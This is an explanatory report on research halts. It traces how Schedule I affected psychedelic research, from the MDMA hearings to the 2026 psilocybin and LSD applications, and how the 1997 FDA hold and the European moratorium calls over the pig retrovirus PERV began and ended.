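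Governments can also lift a restriction before the evidence is complete. In July 2023 Australia became the first country to allow doctors to prescribe psilocybin and MDMA nationally, in limited circumstances. Its regulator had announced the change only eight months after deciding against it. Barber, Gardner and Carter (2024), in *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine*, attribute the reversal largely to lobbying by a well-connected charity, and note that Australian scientists had completed little psychedelic research of their own.

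### A judge overruled

The scheduling of MDMA (ecstasy) is a good test of how officials treated evidence against a ban, because they had to hear that evidence in public. MDMA is not a classic psychedelic, but therapists used it in a similar way. In the early 1980s some American psychiatrists and counsellors were giving it to patients, which was legal because the government had not yet scheduled it.

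Before the DEA proposed placing MDMA in Schedule I in July 1984, it had to ask HHS for a scientific evaluation. According to the First Circuit's ruling in *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987), an FDA official searched the agency's files, found no mention of MDMA, and read the DEA's own paper. HHS then corrected some typographical errors and agreed with the DEA. HHS could learn very little from the lack of records, since the FDA would normally have them only if somebody had applied to test or sell the drug.

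The DEA did not know that therapists were using MDMA, according to MAPS's *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings*. This is the petitioners' account, since MAPS, the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, is the advocacy group Doblin later founded. Doblin and two colleagues collected letters from doctors and scientists and secured a hearing. MAPS's *Documents from the DEA Scheduling Hearing of MDMA, 1984-1988* includes a letter from David Nichols, a professor of medicinal chemistry, who asked the DEA to postpone scheduling until scientists had done more research.

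On 28 May 1985, while the judge was still holding hearings, the DEA announced that it was putting MDMA in Schedule I as an emergency measure. Appeals courts later threw out the order on procedural grounds, as described in the Middle District of Florida's *United States v. Franz* (1993).

The administrative law judge, Francis Young, heard 33 witnesses and received 95 exhibits. In May 1986 he found that MDMA met none of the three criteria for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III, which would have let doctors keep using it. (A later campaign document by DPA and MAPS wrongly gives his recommendation as Schedule II.) The head of the DEA overruled him that October, reasoning that MDMA had no accepted medical use or accepted safety because the FDA had not approved it.

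Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA, appealed and won. The First Circuit pointed out that a drug can lack FDA approval for reasons unrelated to its medical value, such as missing patent information or a misleading label. It also accepted that nobody had a commercial incentive to seek approval for MDMA, because nobody could patent it. The court ordered the DEA to reconsider its decision.

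In February 1988 the DEA put MDMA back in Schedule I under a new eight-part test of medical use. Grinspoon did not appeal a second time, partly because a marijuana case was about to challenge the same test. The D.C. Circuit ruled on that case in 1991 and let the DEA insist on scientific evidence and ignore the opinion of a "respectable minority" of doctors. But it asked how a Schedule I drug could ever meet some of the other criteria, such as being generally available. The DEA then adopted a five-part test that required adequate and well-controlled studies, and the court upheld it in 1994.

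The DEA used three definitions of accepted medical use and reached the same answer about MDMA each time, which suggests that it had settled on the answer first. The answer was still defensible, because Young relied on the testimony of clinicians and nobody had run a controlled trial of MDMA. LSD therapists had been just as confident twenty years earlier, and the results of controlled trials had mostly been disappointing. But the DEA's demand for trials was less reasonable because its own decision made them harder to run. Grinspoon had argued that the DEA gave this problem too little weight, but the court rejected that part of his case.

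### Money, supply and careers

Researchers who got through the paperwork still had to find money for the study. Sandoz's patent on LSD had expired, so a company that funded trials could not have stopped its rivals from selling the same drug. Public funding was scarce too. NIMH had abandoned LSD research in 1974, and the National Institutes of Health funded no psychedelic clinical trials between 2006 and 2020. Australia's first trial of psychedelic therapy began in 2019, but government money arrived only in 2021.

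Donors paid for most of the early revival, and the trials were small. *A rapid narrative review of the clinical evolution of psychedelic treatment* (Kishon, Modlin and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 modern studies as a representative sample, nine of which had fewer than 30 participants. Studies that small can show that a treatment looks promising, but they cannot support a new drug application.

Supply was a smaller problem, though a serious one for a researcher working alone. After Sandoz left, anyone who wanted LSD or psilocybin for a trial had to find a chemist with a DEA registration and satisfy the FDA about how the chemist had made the drug and tested its purity. Abramson already had LSD in the 1960s but had failed to meet the FDA's requirements.

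The evidence on careers comes mainly from interviews. Barber and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian psychedelic researchers in 2021. Several said that they or colleagues they knew had been blocked from even applying to do a study. One clinical psychologist had met psychiatrists who feared for their reputations if their hospitals hosted such trials. A psychiatrist blamed the drugs' association with illegal use: "The science was being stopped by that." These are the recollections of a few people who stayed in the field, and they may have underestimated the scientific objections to their proposals. But such refusals would not appear in regulators' records, because they happen before anyone files an application.

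Publication counts show the size of the gap better than its causes. Petranker and colleagues used the Web of Science database to plot papers on LSD, psilocybin and related terms by year. Output grew in the 1950s and 1960s, stayed low for decades, and recovered in this century. They attribute the slump to prohibition. However, weak trial results and the loss of federal money would have produced a similar slump at about the same time. In August 2026, a federal health agency wrote that Schedule I had hampered psychedelic studies for decades, according to *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (Angell, 2026). The government's concession is significant, but it does not establish how many of those years to blame on Schedule I.

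### New studies under the old law

Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, spent about two years getting permission to give DMT to volunteers. He proposed to measure its physical and mental effects in people who had used psychedelics before, not to treat them. Nichols, the chemist who had written to the DEA about MDMA, made the drug for him. Strassman began in late 1990 and gave about 400 doses to some 60 people over the next five years. By comparison, Petranker and colleagues estimate that more than 40,000 people received LSD between 1950 and 1965.

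The FDA had recently assigned such applications to a new group of reviewers, and Doblin credits them with much of the change. By his account, their predecessors had rejected several proposals to study MDMA in the late 1980s. If he is right, the FDA had imposed something close to a de facto moratorium in addition to the legal restrictions.

In July 1992 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how it should handle research on hallucinogens. The committee advised it to hold these drugs to the same scientific standards as any others, and the agency soon allowed a safety study of MDMA in Los Angeles. This didn't change the law, since the FDA had always been free to judge each study on its merits. But reviewers could now cite the committee's advice if they were criticized for approving a study, and researchers could see that an application was worth the effort.

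MDMA is also a rare case in which we can see which permissions took the time. Michael Mithoefer, a psychiatrist in South Carolina, applied to the FDA on 1 October 2001 to treat patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The FDA agreed about a month later, on 2 November, but he did not treat his first patient until 2004, more than two years after applying. One ethics committee withdrew its approval amid alarm over a paper which reported that MDMA had damaged monkeys' brains. The researchers retracted the paper in 2003 after discovering that they had injected most of the animals with methamphetamine by mistake. The DEA approved Mithoefer's registration early the next year.

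A 2006 study at Johns Hopkins University did the most to make the field respectable. Roland Griffiths, who had built his career studying drugs such as caffeine and sedatives, gave 36 healthy volunteers psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, a stimulant, in another. Twenty-two had what the researchers classed as a complete mystical experience on psilocybin, compared with four on the stimulant. Two months later, two-thirds rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. The study showed that a leading medical school could give people high doses without a disaster or a scandal, though it did not show that psilocybin treats any illness. Kishon and colleagues date the revival of clinical research to 2006.

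### What changed if the law did not

By the time trials resumed, the FDA had different reviewers, who were willing to let studies proceed. The researchers applying were also new. They asked modest questions at first and screened participants carefully, and those at well-known universities had reputations that made them hard to dismiss as enthusiasts. Wealthy donors had replaced the federal funders, and the panic over street LSD had had twenty years to fade.

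Investors came later, once companies had found a way around the patent problem. Chemists have known about psilocybin since the 1950s, so nobody can patent the molecule itself, but Compass patented its own synthetic form. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) counts those patents among Compass's advantages over its main rival, the Usona Institute, a nonprofit in Wisconsin. The FDA also helped by designating MDMA (2017) and Compass's psilocybin (2018) as Breakthrough Therapies, a status that gives developers closer guidance on drugs that may greatly improve on existing treatments. It did this while both drugs were still in Schedule I, the category for drugs with no officially accepted medical use.

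This suggests that Schedule I was more a hindrance to research than a ban. Strassman and Mithoefer each waited about two years for permissions, and only some of that delay was due to the schedule. A two-year delay to each project does not explain a fourteen-year gap. The prospect of delay could explain much more of the gap if it deterred most researchers from starting, but they also had other reasons to stay away at the time. When money and official goodwill returned, the same paperwork stopped very few of them.

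### The 2024 refusal of MDMA therapy

MDMA was the first of these drugs to reach the end of the approval process. Lykos Therapeutics, a company that MAPS had created, submitted results from two phase 3 trials, the large final trials that a sponsor runs before applying for approval. Patients with PTSD had three sessions with either MDMA or a placebo, and both groups received the same psychotherapy. In the first trial, 67% of the MDMA group no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 32% of the placebo group. In the second, the figures were 71% and 48%.

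In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA refused approval in August and asked for another phase 3 trial.

Blinding was a central problem, as it had been in the 1960s. When the second trial's patients guessed which treatment they had received, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group were right. The FDA also questioned how long the benefit lasted. And the researchers had not systematically recorded effects such as euphoria, data the agency needed to judge the drug's potential for abuse. Schedule I had little to do with these faults, as a company can, for example, record euphoria whatever schedule a drug is in.

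Lykos has since become Resilient Pharmaceuticals, and it refiled its application in the summer of 2026, according to Psychedelic Alpha.

### Psilocybin and LSD for depression

The newer trials are larger. Most measure depression on the MADRS, a 60-point scale on which a higher score means worse symptoms.

| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass phase 2b, 2022 | 233 with treatment-resistant depression | One dose of psilocybin: 25, 10 or 1 mg | 25 mg lowered scores by 6.6 points more than 1 mg at 3 weeks |
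| COMP005 (Compass phase 3), 2025 | 258 with treatment-resistant depression | One 25 mg dose of psilocybin; placebo | Psilocybin lowered scores by 3.6 points more at 6 weeks |
| COMP006 (Compass phase 3), 2026 | More than 500 with treatment-resistant depression | Two doses of psilocybin: 25, 10 or 1 mg each | 39% of the 25 mg group improved by week 6 and stayed better to week 26 |
| EMERGE (Definium phase 3), 2026 | 149 with major depression | One 100-microgram dose of LSD; placebo | LSD lowered scores by 8.1 points more at 6 weeks |

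Kuntz compares the 39% with the 25% in COMP005, where patients took one dose, and concludes that a second dose helps some people. But these were separate trials, and neither randomly assigned patients to one dose or two. The threshold for improvement was also low: a patient's score had to fall by only a quarter, while psychiatrists usually require a fall of half. Without the matching rates for the control groups, we can't tell how much of the 39% was due to the drug.

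The LSD trial used the stricter threshold. Cara (2026) reports in *LSD Just Passed Its Biggest Test Yet for Treating Depression* that 35% of the LSD group had improved by at least half at six weeks, against 7% on placebo. Remission rates were 12% on LSD and 3% on placebo. The advantage was slightly smaller by week 12. In June the company was waiting for the results of a second trial, which regulators typically require.

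The placebo rate of 7% is very low, since in trials of ordinary antidepressants a third or more of placebo patients often see their symptoms fall by half. These patients may have had depression that was unusually hard to treat. It is also likely that many realised within an hour or two that they had not received LSD, and that disappointment kept their scores high. In that case, part of the 8.1 points comes from the placebo group doing badly. Compass's low-dose comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it, because 1 mg of psilocybin has hardly any noticeable effect.

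### Where the applications stand

Psychedelic Alpha reported that Usona completed its own new drug application for psilocybin at the start of November 2026, a week before Compass. If that is right, Compass's was the second. *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) dates the start of Usona's phase 3 trial to March 2024. Usona wants approval for major depression in general, which would cover many more patients than Compass's application.

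Both sponsors had expected an answer within one or two months, because in April the FDA had given them vouchers for very fast reviews. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the voucher programme, but HHS says the programme continues. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) says a decision could now come in 2027, and notes that neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed Usona's filing. After any approval, the DEA and individual states would still have to reschedule the product before Compass could sell it.

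The April vouchers followed an executive order, the White House's *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026). The order also directs the Attorney General to review the scheduling of any product that has succeeded in phase 3 trials for a serious mental illness, so that rescheduling can follow approval quickly. This should shorten the last step of the loop, but the loop remains because only "specific products" that the FDA approves would benefit. The sponsor still has to pay for the large trials while the drug is in Schedule I.

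There may be another way to establish accepted medical use. In 2024 the Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and endorsed an alternative from HHS. Under the HHS test, a drug could qualify without an NDA or large trials if licensed practitioners already had widespread experience with it under state programmes and some credible science supported the use. Mikos (2024), in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, points out that advocates could use the same test for other drugs.

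The HHS test has helped marijuana, up to a point. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, as Manatt's *DOJ Reclassifies Medical Marijuana, Launches Broader Rescheduling and Federal Registration Process* explains. A DEA judge then stayed the broader rescheduling effort, according to Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* of 5 October 2026. The test would be harder for psilocybin to meet, because Oregon and Colorado run their programmes as non-medical services, which produce little of the medical experience that HHS looks for.

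The DEA is still adding drugs to Schedule I. In September 2026 it proposed adding five more compounds from the same chemical family as psilocybin and DMT. One is tied to a treatment for postpartum depression that already has Breakthrough Therapy designation, according to *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (Jaster, 2026), a press release from a student group that opposes the proposal. A critic quoted in *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics* (Gorsline, 2026) accused the DEA of doing "everything they can to obstruct its development". The treatment's sponsor could continue its trials under Schedule I, as Compass did, but would need more permissions.

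Supply, at least, is no longer a constraint. Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026) reports that in November the DEA proposed raising the 2026 limit on American psilocybin production from 50,000 to 60,000 grams, enough for 2.4 million doses of 25 mg. The LSD quota is 1,200 grams, enough for 12 million doses of the size that EMERGE tested. These limits also cover exports and reserve stocks, and actual production may be far lower.

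### What the lost decades cost

If psilocybin or LSD wins approval for depression, it will be natural to conclude that patients could have had the treatment a generation ago. The Johns Hopkins group won approval to restart psychedelic research in healthy volunteers in 2000, and the first new drug applications for psilocybin followed 26 years later. By a rough calculation, if researchers had kept working after 1976 and taken equally long, they would have filed in 2002, 24 years earlier than they did. Even a modestly effective treatment could have helped many people in that time, since the White House estimates that over 14 million American adults now have a serious mental illness.

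But the calculation assumes that somebody in 1976 was ready to start the same research. The field had focused mostly on alcoholism, where the benefits of LSD faded. Its federal funder had lost interest, and no company wanted the drug. Removing Schedule I would not have changed any of that. Researchers might have turned to depression in the 1980s, or they might have run another decade of small trials that nobody could interpret. Modern results can't show how many of the 24 years were due to the law, because they only measure the drugs' effects.

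Savage's 1973 trial, mostly in patients with depression and anxiety, is the closest early test of the modern idea. It found no advantage for a high dose of LSD at six months. EMERGE found a clear advantage, but it compared the groups for only twelve weeks. Both results could be right if LSD relieves depression for a few months and the effect then wears off. Savage's comparison group may also have benefited from its low dose, which at 50 micrograms was half of what EMERGE gave as a full treatment. A follow-up trial in the late 1970s with earlier measurements and a weaker control dose could have checked both possibilities with the methods of the time, but nobody ran one.

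## Why did a pig virus stop transplant trials in 1997?

The halt on pig tissue trials is much easier to date than the end of psychedelic research, because one agency, the FDA, imposed it on a single day. Unusually, the FDA was protecting patients' families and the general public as well as the patients. That concern led some scientists to propose a wider halt, which would have been much harder to end.

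### A virus in the pig's own DNA

A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. Inside a cell, one of its enzymes copies the RNA into DNA and another inserts the copy into the cell's chromosomes. The cell then uses the viral genes along with its own and makes new virus particles. HIV is a retrovirus, but it inserts itself only into certain kinds of cell, so people do not inherit it in their DNA.

If a retrovirus infects an egg or sperm cell, the animal that develops from that cell has the viral DNA throughout its body and can pass it on like any other gene. Virologists call this inherited DNA an endogenous retrovirus. Weiss recalls in *The discovery of endogenous retroviruses* that when researchers proposed the idea in the late 1960s, one reviewer called it "impossible".

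Pigs have roughly 10 to 100 copies of PERV, depending on the animal and breed (McGregor, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2018, *PERVading strategies and infectious risk for clinical xenotransplantation*). Many copies are too damaged to produce a working virus, and the others don't appear to harm the pig. Two types, PERV-A and PERV-B, occur in all pigs and can infect human cells. A third, PERV-C, occurs in many pigs and infects only pig cells, but it can combine with PERV-A to form a hybrid that multiplies faster in human cells than PERV-A does.

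Clean breeding fails against PERV because piglets have the virus from conception. *Can Antiretroviral Drugs Be Used to Treat Porcine Endogenous Retrovirus (PERV) Infection* (Denner, 2017) lists the methods that rid a herd of most other infections, such as vaccination, caesarean delivery, and keeping piglets from the sow's first milk. These methods work by protecting piglets from catching an infection.

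People have lived alongside pigs for thousands of years, but a transplant puts living pig cells past the barriers of the skin and gut, where they may stay for years. The patient usually also takes drugs to stop the immune system from destroying the transplant, and those drugs weaken the body's defences against viruses.

One of those defences is human serum, which normally destroys PERV that has come from pig cells, but CDC's guideline notes that the virus becomes resistant after a single passage through human cells. This is probably because a retrovirus leaves a cell wrapped in a piece of that cell's membrane. People have antibodies against a sugar on pig membranes, and virus from a human cell no longer has that sugar. Serum might therefore make the first infection difficult but give less protection against later ones, including those spread from person to person.

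### The London experiments

Two virologists, Jonathan Stoye and John Coffin, had already raised the potential problem, according to *Humanising and dehumanising pigs in genomic and transplantation research*. In March 1997 a group at the Institute of Cancer Research in London published the first evidence that the virus could infect human cells.

Patience, Takeuchi and Weiss (1997), in *Infection of human cells by an endogenous retrovirus of pigs*, started with two lines of pig kidney cells that release retrovirus particles spontaneously. They took virus from one line, PK-15, and added it to other cells without the PK-15 cells themselves. It infected pig cells, mink cells and the human kidney cell line 293.

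They then irradiated PK-15 pig cells so that the cells could no longer multiply and take over the dish, and grew them together with human cells. This time the virus infected connective-tissue cells from a fetus, a line from a muscle tumour and three lines of white blood cells, as well as the 293 cells (Denner, 2025, *Co-Cultivation Assays for Detecting Infectious Human-Tropic Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)*). Direct contact may have helped, since many retroviruses pass directly between touching cells.

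The group also examined kidneys, hearts and spleens from domestic pigs, organs that surgeons might transplant. The organs contained multiple copies of PERV, and some of the viral genes were active, but this did not show that the organs were releasing virus that could infect people.

The experiments also could not show what would happen in a patient. PK-15 cells readily release infectious virus, while resting white blood cells from ordinary pigs do not. The 293 cells are unusually easy to infect, probably because they have lost some of their internal defences. Cells in a dish also have no immune system to protect them, whereas even a patient on immunosuppressive drugs retains some antibodies and other defences in the blood. After infecting a cell, the virus would still have to go through several more steps to make a person ill or infectious to others.

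Experts still disagree about how easily PERV infects human cells taken fresh from the body. In a 2025 review, Denner writes that only a strain already adapted to human cells has infected such cells, but McGregor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which virus from PK-15 cells or certain miniature pigs also did. The two reviews agree that laboratory results are a poor guide to what happens in patients.

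Negative results are weak evidence too. A transplanted organ and its recipient each contain many types of cell, so no laboratory can test every pairing. Animal tests don't help much either, because mice and other small animals lack the receptor that PERV uses to enter a cell, and monkeys have a version that doesn't fully work. Denner concludes that only long-term monitoring of human transplant recipients can determine the risk.

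### A risk to people outside the trial

In most trials, the people who bear the risk are also the ones who might benefit, and they can refuse. Someone dying of liver failure might sensibly accept a small chance of catching an unknown virus. But if the virus can spread, the patient's decision also puts a partner, the nurses and eventually strangers at risk, though they haven't agreed to it and don't benefit from the transplant.

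The danger depends on how well the virus spreads. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below one, a single infected patient leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including the patient's own. That is two infections if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the outbreak can keep growing, and the number of people in the original trial hardly matters. Nobody in 1997 knew R for PERV, and it might well have been zero.

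A regulator therefore could not simply compare a trial's expected benefits and harms, as it would for a drug. The guideline that CDC reprinted treats an infectious agent as a possible danger if it can infect people, make them ill and spread between them, or if scientists do not know enough to say whether it can. The London experiments had produced evidence only about infection in a dish.

Because the virus might spread, researchers also had to ask more of patients. People in an ordinary trial can leave whenever they like, but the guideline, completed in 2001, said that recipients of animal tissue should accept long-term or lifelong monitoring, even if the transplant had failed. In December 1997, FDA advisers recommended turning away recipients as blood donors, along with close contacts such as a husband or wife, who had never joined the trial.

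Transplants between humans have also spread infections, including HIV, rabies and hepatitis, and surgeons still perform them. But those diseases were already circulating among people, and doctors knew what to look for. A transplant from a pig could introduce a disease that no human had ever had.

### HIV and mad cow disease

Everyone in this debate had lived through the start of the AIDS epidemic. Relias Media's *Xenograft infection control guidelines near final form* describes researchers who warned that transplants, particularly from baboons, could release a new retrovirus, and noted that HIV had probably come from another species. Cheng's *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* (2015) quotes the Australian infectious disease specialist Peter Collignon, who called xenotransplants "one of the best experiments we could devise" for creating new infections.

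HIV's long silent phase was especially alarming because people with the virus can infect others for years before they feel ill. If PERV behaved the same way, a transplant patient could spread it long before doctors saw any symptoms. Regulators therefore wanted tests that could find the virus in apparently healthy people. The later guideline also called for keeping samples and health records for 50 years, partly because some persistent viruses are slow to cause disease.

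Comparing PERV with HIV was reasonable as a warning about hidden infections, but the two viruses are only distantly related. According to Denner, PERV's enzyme for copying RNA into DNA shares more than 70% of its sequence with those of the mouse and cat leukaemia viruses, but only 22.5% with HIV's. The similarity to the cat virus is still some cause for concern, because that virus spreads between cats and can kill them.

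The influence of mad cow disease is harder to demonstrate. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that the disease had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. Mad cow disease is caused by a prion, a misfolded protein unrelated to retroviruses, and no natural prion disease was known in pigs. Even so, European parliamentarians calling for a moratorium on xenotransplantation in 1999 named both prions and retroviruses as possible causes of pandemics. Mad cow disease probably mattered more by making people distrust official assurances about animals and health, which would have made it difficult for a European government to say that pig organs were safe.

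### The hold of October 1997

The FDA did not act immediately on the London results. Four months later, in July 1997, participants at a federal workshop on cross-species infection agreed that nobody could yet estimate how likely transmission to patients was. They considered small, well-controlled trials appropriate, partly because the trials would help scientists understand the risk.

The FDA imposed the hold on 16 October. Cheng links it to an experiment by the agency's own scientists that confirmed the danger. They used white blood cells from miniature pigs, which showed that the problem extended beyond long-established laboratory lines such as PK-15. Their paper came out in 1998, so if the experiment did prompt the hold, the FDA acted on the results before publication.

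The hold covered pig cells, tissues and organs alike, though most xenotransplant trials at the time used cells. To resume, sponsors had to develop:

- a sensitive test for infectious PERV in the pig material before it went into a patient;
- a way to screen patients for PERV afterwards and follow their health;
- consent forms explaining that PERV could infect human cells in the laboratory, and what that might mean for the patient.

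The FDA asked for the means to detect a PERV infection and for honesty about the danger. It did not ask for proof that PERV was harmless, which would have been impossible to get without more patients. Its requirements were demanding for a small company, but a company could meet them and show that it had.

The agency consulted a panel of outside advisers about the problem on 17 December. By then about 100 patients had received fetal pig brain tissue for Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, or had their blood plasma passed through a device containing pig liver cells. Seachrist, covering the meeting for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that none had tested positive for the virus. But the tests detected only the virus's genetic material in blood cells. No test existed yet for antibodies, which can reveal an infection that genetic tests miss, as happens with some common human viruses.

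Ronald Desrosiers, a Harvard microbiologist on the panel, thought all of these patients might be infected. "I would not transplant tissue that carries a known infectious agent," he said, and he wanted much more laboratory and animal work first. William Lawrence, from the organisation that runs the American organ waiting list, replied that 60,000 people were waiting for organs and that ten would die that day. Antonio Benedi, a transplant recipient and vice president of a group for recipients, said he would have refused his transplant if it might have given his family a virus whose dangers nobody knew.

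Kathryn Zoon, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, called it a chicken-and-egg problem and asked whether to "stop things while you wait to get that data". The problem resembled the loop in Schedule I, because the best evidence about the risk would come from patients, and a halt would mean no new patients. The panel's solution was to test people who had already received pig tissue, conduct more animal studies, and let some trials proceed in the meantime. The FDA soon began lifting the halt one trial at a time, and by late January a Massachusetts company, Diacrin, was again transplanting pig nerve cells.

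The agency was fortunate to have evidence from those 100 patients. If it had imposed the same hold before the first trial, it would have had no human evidence, and Desrosiers's position would have been much harder to answer.

### Bach's call for a moratorium

Some scientists thought the FDA was asking the wrong question. In February 1998, *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation, not just transplants from pigs. Fritz Bach was a transplant immunologist at Harvard who wanted the field to succeed. He was also a consultant to the drug company Novartis, according to The Pharma Letter's *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998). Sandoz, which had abandoned LSD in 1966, bought a leading British developer of pig organs in 1996 and then became part of Novartis. Bach was therefore asking for a halt in a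 field where his client had invested.

Bach presented the argument at a federal workshop in January, shortly before the paper appeared. Vaccination protects a population but occasionally causes a bad reaction in one person. Bach saw xenotransplantation as the reverse, because one person might benefit while the population took the risk. Doctors may not expose a patient to a medical risk without the patient's consent, and Bach thought the same should apply to a community. He wanted trials to wait until the public had considered the risk and had some way to accept or reject it. He and his colleagues also wanted a national body to oversee the field if the moratorium ever ended.

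A community can't consent in quite the way a patient can. A patient's refusal is final, but if any citizen could veto a trial, no trial would ever take place. A vote or a committee has to decide for everybody, including those who object. Democracies handle most shared risks this way, such as pollution and road traffic, but it is closer to political approval than to informed consent. Each country can also approve a trial only on behalf of its own people. Collignon argued that even national rules were inadequate, since viruses cross borders and surgeons might move to the countries with the weakest controls.

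Daniel Salomon, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute, said at the same workshop that he agreed with everything in the paper "except the conclusion". Seachrist reported that Salomon did not think public discussion required a moratorium and felt that Bach's group had ignored the public work already done. For example, the government had published draft guidelines in 1996 and received more than 140 written comments on them. Salomon later went further in a reply written on behalf of two American transplant societies, in which he and his colleagues said that Bach's group had overestimated the risk of infection.

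Salomon was right that people can debate a technology while trials continue. But a debate meant to decide whether the public will accept a risk needs to happen before the public is exposed to it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a few closely monitored trials expose the public to any meaningful risk. Without reliable tests for infection, Bach had the better argument. Such tests might let doctors catch an infection in the first patients before it spread, so the debate could continue alongside the trials. The FDA's demand for tests partly met Bach's concern, though he would have wanted the public to have a say in the decision as well.

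Other opponents of a moratorium worried about delay. Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998), in *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*, agreed that care was needed but thought the FDA and local ethics committees could assess the trials. Cheng quotes their warning that new national bodies would cause "unnecessary delays and avoidable loss of life". The claim about loss of life was optimistic, because in 1998 no pig organ was close to keeping anyone alive for long. The FDA's acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, declined the request for a moratorium but called it a valuable part of the debate.

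Bach's reason for a halt differed from the FDA's and would have needed a different test for ending it. The FDA wanted to know whether sponsors could detect an infection, which a laboratory can determine, while Bach wanted to know whether the public accepted the risk. People could reasonably accept it while the virology was still uncertain, or refuse it after years of clean results because pigs might carry undiscovered viruses. Judging when a public debate has finished is also much harder than judging when a blood test works. The Pharma Letter reported that the scientists wanted trials to stop "until ethical issues" had been resolved, a condition that opponents of xenotransplantation could dispute indefinitely.

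### The Council of Europe's vote

The idea had more support in Europe. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. On 29 January 1999 the assembly voted unanimously for a legally binding moratorium on all clinical xenotransplantation in the member states, and asked governments to seek a worldwide agreement. Jean-François Mattei, a French member, said that the risk was "currently too high to be acceptable", according to BioCentury's *Worried by xenotransplants* (1999).

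The vote itself did not stop any trials, because the assembly could only make recommendations to the governments' representatives. They responded by setting up a working party to study the subject. Italy's National Bioethics Committee (1999) endorsed the call for a moratorium that November.

The conditions for ending this moratorium were much more demanding than the FDA's. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Xenotransplantation* (1999) said that scientists must find methods to "eliminate" the health risks, where the FDA had asked for ways to detect them. It also called for answers to ethical, social and legal questions before trials went ahead, including whether xenotransplantation was acceptable with regard to the animals, which a company could not answer just by meeting the safety requirements.

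## How long did the xenotransplant halts last, and what ended them?

The FDA began to lift its hold on pig tissue trials within about three months. Australia allowed no trials for more than nine years, and Canada never announced an end to its halt. All three governments worried about the same virus and had access to the same studies. They differed mainly in what they wanted settled before allowing trials.

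| Halt | Start | Legal form | Stated reason | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, pig tissue | October 1997 | FDA clinical hold on every trial | PERV could infect human cells, and sponsors lacked good tests for it | From January 1998, trial by trial | Sponsors met the FDA's conditions |
| United States, primate tissue | April 1999 | Non-binding FDA guidance | Too little known about primate viruses | Apparently still in force | – |
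| Australia | August 2000 for one trial, late 2004 for all | Research council's advice to ethics committees | Virus risk, little prospect of benefit, public concern | December 2009, with conditions | A review fixed in advance |
| Canada | After a public consultation in 2001 | None (de facto moratorium) | Public caution, unresolved health risks | No formal end by 2015 | – |
| Britain | 1997 | Case-by-case approval by a national authority | Doubts about safety, benefit and animal welfare | 2006 | The government disbanded the authority |
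| New Zealand | By 2005 | Government moratorium | Infection risk | December 2006 | A switch to case-by-case approval |

### The end of the American hold

The FDA released trials one at a time, so the hold has no single end date. According to Seachrist's report on the federal workshop of 21 and 22 January 1998, Diacrin had already resumed work, so it had waited at most 14 weeks. Cheng says the suspension lasted five months, which would put its end in mid-March. Both accounts can be right if other sponsors took longer than Diacrin to satisfy the agency.

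Diacrin also soon had new trials under way. On 26 January, BioCentury's *Pig cell implants* (1998) described an early trial of fetal pig brain cells in people with severe epilepsy, whose only other option was surgery to remove part of the brain. Seachrist (1998) then reported that the company had begun a phase 2 trial for Parkinson's disease and raised about $9.5 million from existing investors. The Parkinson's trial randomly assigned 18 patients to treatment or a placebo and was double-blind, according to Pihl-Carey. In July, the FDA's standing committee of outside experts unanimously endorsed the advice to allow trials, the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet reported. By then, patients had been receiving pig cells again for six months.

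*Revolutionizing medicine* nevertheless claims that a moratorium effectively stopped clinical and research work for more than 15 years, until modern gene editing arrived. That is wrong for pig cells. *NHMRC takes harder line on xenotransplantation* (Krelle, 2004) quotes the head of Living Cell Technologies, a company developing pig cell treatments, as saying that half a dozen companies had run trials of such treatments in the United States with the FDA's approval. Whole pig organs stayed out of patients for much longer, but rejection was a large part of the reason.

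By the FDA's standard, the hold ended at about the right time. The agency had asked for tests and frank consent forms, and sponsors could supply both. But antibody tests were probably not ready when Diacrin resumed, since only five weeks earlier the virologist Robin Weiss had told the FDA's advisers that they "will take time", as Seachrist reported. Nobody yet knew whether PERV could infect a patient, either.

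### Testing people who had already received pig tissue

The best early evidence on whether the virus infected patients came out after American trials had resumed, so it can't have ended the hold. In August 1998 *The Lancet* published two small studies. One covered ten Swedish diabetics who had received islet cells from pig fetuses between 1990 and 1993. The cells had not reduced their need for insulin, but a biopsy showed that some had survived. The patients were taking immunosuppressive drugs for kidney transplants, which would tend to make infection more likely. Tests for the virus's genetic material and for antibodies against it found no infection. The second study found none in two dialysis patients whose blood had circulated through pig kidneys for over an hour.

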